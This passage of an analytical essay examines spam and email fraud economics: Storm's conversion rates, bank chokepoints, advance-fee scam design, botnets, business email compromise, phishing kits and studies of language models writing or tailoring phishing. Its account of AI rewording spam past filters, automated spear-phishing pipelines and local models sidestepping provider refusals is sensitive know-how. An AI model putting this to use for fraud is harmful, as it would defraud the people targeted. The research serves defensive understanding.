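The choice of offer mattered far more. Storm also sent over 120 million messages that told people to install a program to see an electronic postcard or an April Fool joke. The program was Storm's malware, which the researchers replaced with something harmless. The harmless version ran on 541 computers, so these messages succeeded more than 50 times as often as the pharmacy spam, even though fewer of them reached Gmail inboxes. People were evidently more willing to open a free postcard than to spend $100. An infected computer was worth less to the sender than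 a sale, so the higher success rate doesn't by itself mean a higher yield.

Spam's total revenue was small. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio should be higher, because the revenue is worldwide and the costs are only American. The revenue estimate draws on work by researchers who infiltrated spammers' operations, so it isn't entirely independent of findings like those from Storm.

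### Three banks

By 2010 spammers rarely sold the pills they advertised. Most worked for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid advertisers a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. These programmes needed many things that spam filters don't affect. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which of those things was scarcest.

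Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software by the programme behind them. They then placed more than a hundred orders, and their card issuer told them which bank had received the money.

A single spam sale could involve several countries. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain that the seller had registered in Russia nine days earlier. A computer in China directed visitors to a web server in Brazil, which hosted a shop called Pharmacy Express. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

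Most of these links had plenty of substitutes. Thousands of companies offered hosting, and about 900 accredited registrars sold domain names. But the 76 purchases for which the researchers got payment details went through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Levchenko and colleagues bought from a sample of sites, so that figure assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites. This was true of their own purchases, with two exceptions. The figure also covers only three kinds of goods. Still, even if the real share was somewhat lower, a great many spammers depended on very few banks. Over four more months of orders, the researchers found that many programmes changed banks, but almost always to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared.

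### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers and raised its fines, and brand owners began to use card payments against the people who counterfeited their products. An investigator bought something from a counterfeiter's site and used the payment record to identify the seller's merchant account, the arrangement with a bank that lets a shop accept cards. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which put pressure on the bank. In nearly every case the account disappeared within 30 days.

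*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period. The researchers attempted 676 orders over two years, and 429 succeeded. Whenever a programme stopped using a merchant account, they checked what happened to their next order, and compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that hadn't.

| Next order after an account fell out of use | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
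|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly made programmes lose their banks, but it's less clear from these figures that complaints put any of them out of business. Pharmacies were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop taking payments after a complaint, and the 38% for software is only six of 16 accounts.

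The evidence that software sellers collapsed comes more from what they told each other. In November 2011 one programme announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for this kind of software, and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, but the researchers' own orders broadly support the account. One software programme refused 24 of their 25 orders, and another refused 13 of 14.

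Some of the disruption had other causes. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers failed in the same month, in an unrelated banking crisis. Some sellers had also learned to recognise the researchers' orders, so a refusal didn't always mean that the seller had lost its bank. But McCoy and colleagues had a good explanation for why software sellers suffered more than pharmacies. One large software company complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect more complaints. Complaints about pharmacies were patchier, and the pharmacies had more money to spend on finding another way.

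The sellers who survived adapted in several ways, nearly all of them expensive. Fourteen pharmacy programmes began to hold some orders until they had phoned the customer. Others demanded a photograph of a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription. The programmes wanted to keep out undercover buyers, but these checks also drove away real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

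Some programmes accepted orders only from existing customers, who had made up about 30% of sales in one earlier study. Others replaced brand names with generic names such as sildenafil citrate, so that no brand owner could complain, and hoped American customers would recognise the generic names. Many told the bank they were selling groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to around 70% by mid-2012, but a bank that noticed could close the account without waiting for a complaint. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car-hire company. Attempts to switch software customers to PayPal or Bitcoin apparently failed.

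In the formula, demands for documents and unfamiliar drug names lowered c, while the riskier payment arrangements lowered v or raised F. These adaptations, some of them ingenious, left the sellers earning less than before the complaints started. Two software programmes adapted at lower cost. They removed the complaining company's products, went on selling counterfeits of other companies' products, and kept their banks.

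### Why a bank is harder to replace than a word

Rewording a message was free, and a new domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk and took minutes to set up. But Levchenko and colleagues found no one who would supply a payment account for this kind of business in less than five days, and getting one directly from a bank could take weeks.

The seller could also lose money it had already earned. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10% of those merchants' revenue for three to six months, in case customers demanded refunds. If a programme takes $2 million a month and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days, the bank is holding about $1.2 million at any time. The programme may lose that money if the bank closes its account over a complaint, whereas a blocked message costs the sender a tiny fraction of a cent.

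Volume doesn't help here either, because sending messages gives spammers no practice in persuading a bank. A programme that changes banks every two months gets six attempts a year. Unlike a filter, a bank has staff who can ask for company documents, refuse an entire line of business and remember who caused them trouble.

The sellers also could not easily hide the bank while they were using it. An undercover buyer needed to complete only one purchase, for a few tens of dollars, to get a transaction record that identified the account. The sellers could make buying harder, but they could not make it impossible without losing all their customers.

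Payment pressure depends on companies being willing to act, and Levchenko and colleagues noted that the goods were not clearly illegal in every country where the banks operated. They thought it might be quicker for American card issuers to refuse certain payments to those banks. Payment pressure also needs persistence, as the uneven results for pharmacies show. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that it also limited services that rent out floods of internet traffic to knock websites offline. But it is of little use against a fraudster who persuades victims to send money by bank transfer or in cash, because the fraudster doesn't need a merchant account.

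### Crude on purpose

Much fraud of that kind looks incompetent. Most people recognise an email about a dead general's fortune in Lagos as a scam before they finish the first line, though a sender with years of practice could surely write a more convincing one. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that a more convincing story might earn less.

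The scammer asks for a fee to release the fortune, then another, and may spend weeks writing to each person who replies. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence takes real work, and most people who reply will drop out before they pay. The formula at the start of this section leaves this out. If a share q of the people who receive the message reply, and each reply costs r to follow up, the profit becomes

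N × (d × (c × v − q × r) − s) − F.

A more believable message raises c, because more people eventually pay. But it may raise q much faster, because it also attracts people who will recognise the scam after a few emails and stop replying. Suppose a scammer can choose between two messages, each victim who pays is worth $2,000, and handling each reply costs $20 in labour.

| | Plausible message | Absurd message |
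|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Victims who pay | 8 | 5 |
| Takings | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit at $20 per reply | −$4,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit at $1 per reply | $15,000 | $9,900 |

In this invented example, each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle. The absurd message loses three victims but avoids 900 pointless conversations. Because the scammer can't tell which recipients are gullible, he earns more by sending a message that only gullible people will answer.

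Herley treated the scammer's choice of targets as a classification problem, like the filter's. A false positive for the scammer is a person who takes up time and never pays. The rarer the real victims are, the more selective the scammer has to be, and Herley calculated that a tenfold drop in their density could cause a thousandfold drop in the number of victims found. It is also hard to learn to recognise likely victims, because a scammer has to find many victims to learn this and needs the same skill to make money.

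Crude messages can be the most profitable, but we can't conclude from this argument that scammers write them for that reason. Some scammers may just write badly, or copy a letter that somebody else used. Selection could again produce the same result without scammers understanding the economics. If those with plausible stories wear themselves out on hopeless conversations and give up, most of the scammers who remain will be the ones with absurd stories.

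It also doesn't explain all badly written spam. When someone clicked on Storm's pharmacy link, a website took the order and nobody had to write back, so r was close to zero and the spammers had nothing to gain from putting off doubtful customers. Clumsy wording in that kind of spam is more likely to come from attempts to evade filters, or from spammers not caring.

For advance-fee fraud, though, the quality of the first email is a poor measure of the sender's skill. A scammer who can write a convincing letter may have good reason not to send it. Better letters would not be clear evidence of learning either, because a change in costs could also explain them. In the example, the plausible message becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $6.70, and a language model can carry on much of the correspondence for far less than that. A scammer who uses one no longer needs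 to turn cautious people away at the start, and could begin to pursue them without having learned anything from the millions of crude emails sent before.

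## Where did the large gains in email crime come from?

Filters and payment pressure mostly reduced what spammers earned per message, however cleverly they responded. Yet criminals now make far more from email than they did in the days of pharmacy spam. Three developments account for much of the gain: hijacked computers made sending very cheap, criminals began to impersonate colleagues and suppliers to obtain large payments, and people with little skill could rent ready-made phishing tools. If attackers learn from sending in volume, people who had spent years sending crude spam should be behind these changes.

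### Hijacked computers

Spammers were using other people's machines well before botnets. In the mid-1990s, according to Kaspersky's *The evolution of spam*, any mail server would forward a message from anyone to anyone, and spammers used these open relays to hide where their mail came from. When administrators began to close the relays, spammers switched to dial-up connections, which gave them a new address for every session. After internet providers limited how much mail a customer could send per session, spammers moved to home broadband modems, many of which contained an unprotected proxy that anyone could send mail through.

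This is a fair example of ordinary spammers adapting, but each time they only had to find something others had left open. Breaking into millions of home computers took different skills.

Sobig, a worm that spread by emailing copies of itself, first appeared in January 2003. Seltzer (2004), in *Who Wrote Sobig?*, thought it was the first big email worm that let spammers send mail through the computers it infected. Each version expired after a few weeks, and a new one usually followed. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure and others speculated that somebody was writing the worm under contract for spammers, and that the expiry dates enforced the contract.

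Nobody has established who wrote the worm. In 2004 an anonymous report blamed the owner of Send-Safe, a Russian company that made bulk-mailing software, or his developers. It said the worm and Send-Safe's product shared long stretches of identical machine code and their release dates looked coordinated. The owner denied it and called the timing a coincidence, and Seltzer couldn't verify the technical claims.

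If Hypponen was right, a programmer sold a skill to spammers. The anonymous report instead describes the inventor as already a professional supplier, though one who had made money and gained expertise in the spam business. In neither account did a low-end spammer learn to write worms by sending bad spam.

The basic idea wasn't new either. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) points out that attackers used centrally controlled networks of hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic in the early 2000s. Many operators sent their commands over Internet Relay Chat, an ordinary chat system.

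Accounts differ on how much worms mattered. Securelist's *Sobig.c celebrates anniversary* traces the alliance between virus writers and spammers to the worm's third version, which spammers' technology helped spread to millions of addresses within hours. McWilliams (2005), in *Spammer readme*, was doubtful. Netsky, the biggest worm of 2004, gave its author no way to control the infected machines, and people who watched botnets said that they grew mostly through hijacked computers scanning the internet for other vulnerable machines.

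By then an unskilled spammer didn't need to know any of this. Most popular bulk-mailing programs could import a list of proxies, and sellers on message boards rented proxies out by the week. McWilliams saw 4,000 offered for as little as $50, or just over a cent each, while those advertised as fast could cost 60 cents each.

Even people who built botnets bought parts of them. Sophos found that Srizbi's creator seemed to prefer to spread this large spam botnet with MPack, a ready-made kit for infecting computers through websites. One infected machine also had nine other spam programs competing for its processor and internet connection.

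### Four months without McColo

On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. McColo hosted the control servers for six major botnets, so the computers in those botnets were still infected but no longer received instructions.

Google (2009) measured a 70% drop in spam after the shutdown, followed by a 156% rise by January, which brought spam to about 77% of its level before the shutdown. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam was back to its old level by the second half of March. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) put the full recovery at four months, although volumes had started to rise after two weeks.

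Some people would have noticed little relief after the McColo shutdown, because some of the spam that disappeared had been very easy to block. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For a few of those customers, the provider rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist. This had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but stopped only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Spam from blacklisted computers also fell by more than spam as a whole, so a system that relied only on blacklists would have seen a smaller drop in the spam it let through.

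Later shutdowns reduced spam for even less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered less than a month after the shutdown of the host 3FN and two days after that of Real Host. Defenders then attacked the botnets directly. They crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and targeted several others, but spam held fairly steady in early 2010. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet would "simply buy, rent, or deploy another."

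Hosting had therefore been a chokepoint (a resource that many attackers depend on and few suppliers provide) only briefly. Google suspected that spammers had rebuilt their botnets to be sturdier and to send less from any one place, so as not to expose another host. This was a guess based on volume figures. If it was right, it is a good example of attackers learning, but they learned from one major failure rather than from millions of blocked messages. Only the few people who ran botnets would have had to learn, since their customers could simply find another supplier.

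Botnets came closer to a breakthrough than anything spammers developed in response to filters, because sending stayed cheap after defenders responded. The volume figures can't show how much of the saving spammers kept as profit.

### How a cybercrime grows

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship. It divides the growth of a new crime into six stages, from the conditions that make it possible to whatever stops it growing. The stages fit botnets quite well.

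| Stage | What it means | Spam botnets |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible and worthwhile | Home computers are always online, and spammers need to hide after the laws of 2003 |
| Barriers to entry | A newcomer needs skills or resources | Somebody has to write the malware and keep control of infected machines |
| Pathways to scale | The crime can grow beyond a few experiments | Infected machines recruit others, and operators rent them out by the week |
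| Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Control servers sit with a few hosts, and blacklists identify infected machines |
| Weak defenders | Nobody with the power to stop it does so | Owners don't notice the infection, and complaints about McColo achieve nothing for a long time |
| Saturation | Competition or a shortage of victims limits growth | Rival programs share the same machines, and spam's total revenue is small |

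The Register (2008) attributes the rise of spam botnets to the spread of always-on broadband and to the anti-spam laws of 2003, which made anonymity more valuable. These preconditions had little to do with spammers' skill. Even a highly skilled spammer in 1996 would have had few suitable computers to hijack.

Practice matters most at the barriers to entry, and the renters relied on others to get past those. Botnet operators did have to learn at the bottlenecks, as the recovery from McColo's shutdown suggests. The account is more useful for organising a history than for proving what caused it, since almost any crime that grew must have had some preconditions and some way to scale. It still helps to separate the stages where skill matters from those where a criminal mostly needs good timing or a supplier.

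### One email to the accounts department

In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier by email to persuade someone to make a payment. For example, the criminal might ask the accounts department to pay an invoice using new bank details. The email may come from a lookalike address or from a real mailbox that someone has broken into.

Losses grew very fast after the FBI began counting them in late 2013. Krebs on Security (2015) reported the first two American totals. Later figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose notice *Business E-mail Compromise* gave a worldwide total in 2016. For 2025, CyberScoop reports losses of almost $3.05 billion, which IC3 ranks second only to the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) gives the number of complaints.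 The averages below were calculated by simple division.

| Period | Victims or complaints | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to December 2014, US | 1,198 | $179 million | $149,000 |
| October 2013 to August 2015, US | over 7,000 | nearly $750 million | about $107,000 |
| Up to May 2016, worldwide | 22,143 | $3.09 billion | $139,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | almost $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

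The first three rows are running totals and the last covers a single year, so the number of victims per year clearly rose. The average loss didn't, even before adjusting for inflation. This suggests that the fraud spread to more criminals and more victims without each success becoming more valuable. The comparison is rough, because the 2016 total includes money that criminals tried to take but didn't get, and later totals may include smaller victims. The figures also leave out failed attempts, so they wouldn't show a rise in the success rate from, say, one attempt in 500 to one in 50.

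Storm's spammers earned roughly $4 per million pharmacy advertisements, so they would have needed to send about 31 billion to earn what the average victim of business email compromise (BEC) lost in 2025. Criminals keep less than the victim loses, because banks recover some of the money and accomplices take a share, but the difference from bulk advertising is still very large.

Most of this gain came from choosing a different kind of victim. A company that regularly wires $100,000 to suppliers can lose that much to one believable request, while a person who answers an advertisement for pills will probably spend about $100. Business email compromise also requires very few messages, so filters have few examples to learn from.

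Nobody knows who invented business email compromise (BEC). People had used false invoices and impersonated company directors long before email, so there may not have been a single inventor. Advance-fee fraudsters are plausible candidates, because they already knew how to persuade people by correspondence to send money abroad. If many of them did move into BEC, this would be the best example of low-end spammers moving on to much more harmful crime. But the FBI's totals only count complaints, so they can't be used to work out how many of today's BEC fraudsters started in advance-fee fraud.

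Business email compromise (BEC) relies almost entirely on ordinary business practices. According to the 2016 notice, fraudsters use whichever payment method is normal for the victim, and in 2025 most of the money still went by wire transfer. A beginner can copy the whole scheme from someone else's description, without any special software. Getting into a real mailbox is harder, and rented phishing tools help with that.

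### Phishing for rent

A phishing kit is a ready-made fake login page with software that collects whatever victims type into it. Buyers of early kits had to find hosting, install the files and keep the page online themselves. Phishing-as-a-service providers do most of this for a fee.

The author of the first kit is unknown, and so is the first person to rent one out. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* explains convincingly why criminal tools in general became services. Early tools were so hard to use that a second market grew up to help customers configure and run them. As the tools improved, sellers found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together. Legitimate software companies made a similar change when they switched from selling programs on discs to charging for access.

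Collier and Clayton (2022) wrote in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that the kits had "barely changed in 15 years." Sellers of criminal tools put more effort into attractive control panels, flash sales and presenting trivial changes as new attacks than into improving the technology. Customers could therefore get much better results than they would have managed alone, even though the technology had hardly improved.

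Kits that defeat one-time login codes are an important exception. Many services ask for a short-lived code as well as a password, so a stolen password is useless by itself. With one of these kits, the criminal gets into the account when the victim enters a correct code on what looks like the usual page. Professional security testers use tools with the same effect, but it isn't clear whether they or criminals had the idea first.

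The new kits are a real technical improvement, and customers can use them without understanding how they work. It is less clear whether phishing became more profitable than before. One-time codes had made stolen passwords less valuable, so the kits partly restored what criminals had lost. Passkeys and hardware security keys protect against these kits because they work only with the genuine website, but many accounts don't use them yet.

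Renting also changes who can learn from volume. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 1,000 phishing messages. Each customer sees only a handful of successes, too few to learn much from. A supplier who hosts all their phishing pages can compare results across a million messages, much as a large email provider can pool complaints. If any attackers learn from a mass of crude attempts, it is most likely these suppliers.

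There is some reason to doubt that high-volume attackers learn much from their repeated attempts. Collier and Clayton describe the people who run criminal infrastructure as working largely by trial and error, often finding something that works without knowing why. *Crime is boring* argues that cybercrime has become an industry in which low-paid contractors do tedious maintenance. Such work mainly gives them practice at routine tasks like restarting servers, rather than at making attacks more effective.

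### Who does the inventing?

Collier and Clayton argue that criminals very rarely create new kinds of attack. Usually, academics and security professionals find them and publish the details, or states find them and keep them secret. Skilled intruders then work out how to use these discoveries in practice, and tool builders package them for others. People further along this chain do most of the direct harm. Collier and Clayton call them entrepreneurs because their success depends much more on marketing, organisation and a workable scheme than on technical knowledge.

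One of their examples is a 17-year-old from Lincolnshire who copied a gift-voucher website in 2020 and bought Google adverts that placed the copy above the real site. The fake site took £6,000 in a week. Police later found that his PayPal accounts had received £323,000. He had invested £200,000 in cryptocurrency, which was worth over £2 million by the time of his trial. The police called it "a sophisticated cyber fraud", although he had relied on a copied website, ordinary advertising and a lucky investment.

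Such descriptions are common because almost everyone benefits from them. Victims look less careless if their attackers were brilliant, security companies have products to sell, and the police have an excuse when they don't catch anyone. When attackers stole customer data from the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company described them as very smart. They turned out to be teenagers using a method that dated from before they were born. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* (2019) likewise defines BEC as "a sophisticated scam", although the fraud can consist of one email and a bank account number.

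The claim that criminals seldom invent seems right for the technical parts of the three cases, though there is some doubt about Sobig and the kits that defeat login codes. The claim rests on long observation of criminal markets rather than a count of inventions, and criminals who did invent something would have good reason to hide it.

But criminals can become much more harmful without inventing any technology. *Stand-Alone Complex* makes the same distinction as Collier and Clayton, finding little capacity for frontier research in the criminal underground but considerable skill in adapting mature technology and devising business models. BEC shows how profitable those skills can be. Defenders who watch only for new techniques could easily miss new ways of making money from existing ones.

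### What spam paid for

The best argument for the hypothesis is that, even if spammers' messages didn't improve as they sent more of them, the profits could have paid for tools and specialists that made later crimes possible.

Criminals can't easily raise money from outside investors, so they have to fund new products from profits. A summary of *Silicon den* by its authors, on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compares cybercrime to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall." Spam brought in an estimated $200 million a year, which was modest for a worldwide industry but a lot for one that needed only a few good programmers. Kaspersky describes spammers reinvesting profits in ways to evade filters.

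The markets that served spam could also serve other crimes. Thomas and colleagues trace part of the criminal economy to early partnerships between malware authors and spammers, who wanted to hide where their mail came from. Once the partners controlled infected computers, they found other uses for them, such as stealing passwords and card numbers. Criminals no longer had to do everything themselves. In one example, a spammer selling fake handbags on Twitter relies on separate suppliers for accounts, proxies, phone verification, hosting and payments.

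These markets could also find skilled people without training anyone. An affiliate programme might take on hundreds or thousands of advertisers, most of them completely ineffective. Because it paid only commission, it lost little on the bad ones and kept the business of the good ones. According to Thomas and colleagues, criminals tested new schemes in a similar way. Most schemes failed, but other criminals copied the few that made a lot of money, including fake antivirus software and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This was selection among people and business ideas, although it does look like learning from a mass of weak attempts.

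There is some direct evidence of people moving from spam to worse crimes. The clearest case is Peter Levashov, a Russian who pleaded guilty in an American court in 2018. He ran botnets from the late 1990s until 2017, including Storm and its successors Waledac and Kelihos, and distributed banking malware and ransomware as well as spam. An operator could therefore move from advertising pills to helping people steal from bank accounts with much the same kind of equipment.

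McWilliams reported in 2005 that botnet operators had begun installing adware on their machines for commission instead of renting them to spammers. This shows how easily they could redirect a botnet when something else paid better, though adware, which shows unwanted advertisements, wasn't necessarily a more harmful use.

Levashov's case is strong evidence that spam's equipment and skills carried over to other crimes, but it doesn't do much to show that crude attackers become good ones, because he was among the world's most successful spammers and had run botnets for years. To show that ordinary spammers learned, researchers would need to follow a large group of them and see how many later did something more harmful. Famous cases can't show this, because investigators rarely document spammers who did poorly and quit within months.

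It's also hard to know what would have happened without spam. Criminals could have paid for malware with the proceeds of stolen cards, which were traded early on in markets such as the forum Shadowcrew. Spam probably made botnets arrive sooner and grow larger, since it gave every hijacked computer an immediate use. Its contribution to BEC is less certain. Some of those frauds start when criminals use a rented phishing kit to help break into a mailbox, but others need only a plausible email and somewhere to send the money.

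## What has AI changed in mass spam and phishing?

A language model can write a plausible email in good English in seconds, for a fraction of a cent. Fraudsters who write badly can now send well-written messages. Better writing raises profits only if more messages arrive or more readers act on them, so the amount of AI-written spam has to be considered separately from what it earns.

### How much of it does AI write?

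Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, all detected by the security company Barracuda Networks. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular message, but almost no spammer used a language model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers therefore used the older mail to measure how often three detectors of AI-written text wrongly flag human writing. They also generated a varied set of emails with language models to test the detectors on text that was certainly AI-written.

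A detector that rarely flags human writing is more likely to underestimate the share of AI-written mail than to overestimate it. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the mail from before ChatGPT and 50% of the mail from a recent month. If it recognises every AI-written message, just under half of the recent mail is AI-written. If it recognises only nine in ten, the true share is 55%.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written messages after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages by April 2025.

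These are shares of messages, so a few very busy senders could account for much of the 51%. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* suggests that AI's share of BEC is lower than its share of spam because BEC requires precision. The measured share may also be lower because most BEC fraudsters open with something like "Are you at your desk?", which nobody needs a language model to write and which gives a detector very little text to analyze.

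Later figures are higher but harder to interpret. KnowBe4's *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) reports that 86% of phishing attacks over six months had "some level of AI assistance". KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training, and "some level" could cover anything from writing the whole email to correcting its punctuation. Detection is also getting harder. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a mathematical result that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes statistically more like human text. The company also points out that most AI-written text is harmless, so a filter can't simply block it.

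The Barracuda data can't show whether AI-written emails succeed more often, because they contain only messages that the company caught. The sample also understates the share of spam written with AI if AI helps spam get past filters, and overstates it if AI-written spam is easier to catch than other spam.

### Polish and variety

The AI-written emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they conveyed about the same urgency, and the fraud itself had hardly changed. Hao told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce mistakes (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

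Hao and colleagues also found groups of emails that seemed to be rewordings of a single message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells better. Such testing would be good evidence that spammers learn from volume, but the emails don't show whether anyone recorded how each version did. A spammer who only wanted to stop a matching program from recognising the copies would produce the same mail.

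Heavy rewording makes testing harder. A million messages split among a thousand versions leaves a thousand copies of each, far too few to compare sales. Testing on clicks is more practical, because a phisher would need only about 3,400 copies of each version to tell a 5% click rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence. Phishers could already run that test twenty years ago with tracking links.

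Language models easily produce varied text. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested five models that wrote several emails to each person using that person's social media posts. Two emails to the same person shared, on average, only about a fifth of their combined vocabulary. Older bulk-mailing programs inserted random words or swapped synonyms, which left much of the text intact for a filter to match.

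### Old spam in new words

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested how rewording spam affects a content filter. They took spam that SpamAssassin had caught and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a cheap OpenAI model, to make it less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping all the links. For comparison, they also replaced words using a dictionary of more than 750 spam-like expressions.

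They ran everything twice, once with the original headers and once with nearly all of them removed. Headers record how a message travelled and what software sent it.

| Spam the filter had caught | Got through after word substitution | Got through after AI rewording |
|---|---|---|
| With original headers | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) |
| With most headers removed | 0 of 189 | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

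The 73.7% figure applies only to messages without most of their headers. With the headers intact, the filter caught more than 90% of the reworded spam. Rewording worked clearly better than word substitution in both cases, which makes sense because replacing one suspicious word leaves the rest of the sales pitch in place.

Josten and Weis also report that SpamAssassin classed 95.8% of the stripped-down spam as legitimate after AI rewording. With most headers gone, it had already missed 1,902 of the 2,091 messages in their original wording, and the AI's rewording added another 101.

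This setup poorly represents the defences a spammer faces today. The spam was almost 20 years old, and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings. Josten and Weis couldn't tell how much of the result came from their method and how much from the old data and the choice of filter. A large provider also checks the sender's reputation and where the links lead, neither of which changes when a model rewrites the text. It would also soon receive complaints from users about the reworded spam, whereas the filter in this experiment never learned from it.

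GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. These refusals hindered people using OpenAI's service but not those running a model on their own computer.

The rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 for a million individually reworded emails. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned its senders about $4 per million emails, so a pill seller would have to send each version to many people to cover the cost of rewording. With 1,000 recipients per version, that cost falls to $1.70 per million emails sent.

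### Three cents a message

Spear phishing, which tailors each message to its recipient, used to require someone to read about each target. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues automated this work in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* and tested it on the staff of a German university, with the university's approval. Of its 7,741 employees, 4,010 had email addresses linked to public information.

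For each of those addresses, a program ran a web search and downloaded the first five pages. One language model extracted the information about the person, and a second condensed it into a short profile. A third chose a suitable fictitious sender, such as a conference organiser or an academic collaborator, and a fourth wrote the email. All four were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they are used for. The largest had 14 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card.

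Other employees received a generic email written by either a person or GPT-4o. A senior security researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 people by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing for each.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
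| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

The first two rows are relevant to the half of all spam that AI now writes. The generic AI email was a fluent invitation to a survey. It did no better than an ordinary password-reset scam like those the university had already used in training, so good prose alone didn't help the attacker here. Tailoring the emails helped, and the security researcher was much better at it than the small models, although with only 99 emails the researcher's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%.

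The searches cost $20 and the computing about $100, or $0.03 per email. Taken together, the two generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, so each extra click from AI tailoring cost

$0.03 ÷ (0.100 − 0.039) = $0.49.

That comparison overstates the AI's effect a little, because people with public profiles also clicked more on generic emails. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to a random sample of people with public profiles, and 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, rather than the 2.7 the researchers emphasise, and each extra click cost roughly $0.66.

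The gain also depended on how much the program had found out about the person, though not in the direction one would expect.

| Length of the person's profile | Generic email | AI-tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Tailoring roughly doubled clicks among people with short or medium profiles and made hardly any difference among those with the longest. Each generic rate is based on only ten to twelve clicks, but the drop in the last column is too large to be chance. The models put the two or three facts from a short profile directly into the email, but when they had a lot of material, they paraphrased and went off topic. People with long profiles may also be more used to invitations from strangers.

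### What happens to the trade-off between reach and tailoring?

Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and a researched one to a few. A researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In the same time, an AI model running on one graphics card could have written about 930 emails for about $28. At a 10% click rate, those would get 93 clicks.

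Human-written emails still make sense when targets are scarce. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people and pays a writer $20 an hour. AI-written emails get 100 clicks for $30, and the writer's emails get 242 for about $2,330. The additional 142 clicks cost about $16 each, which is worth paying if one of them leads to a company's payments system, but not if the attacker is selling pills.

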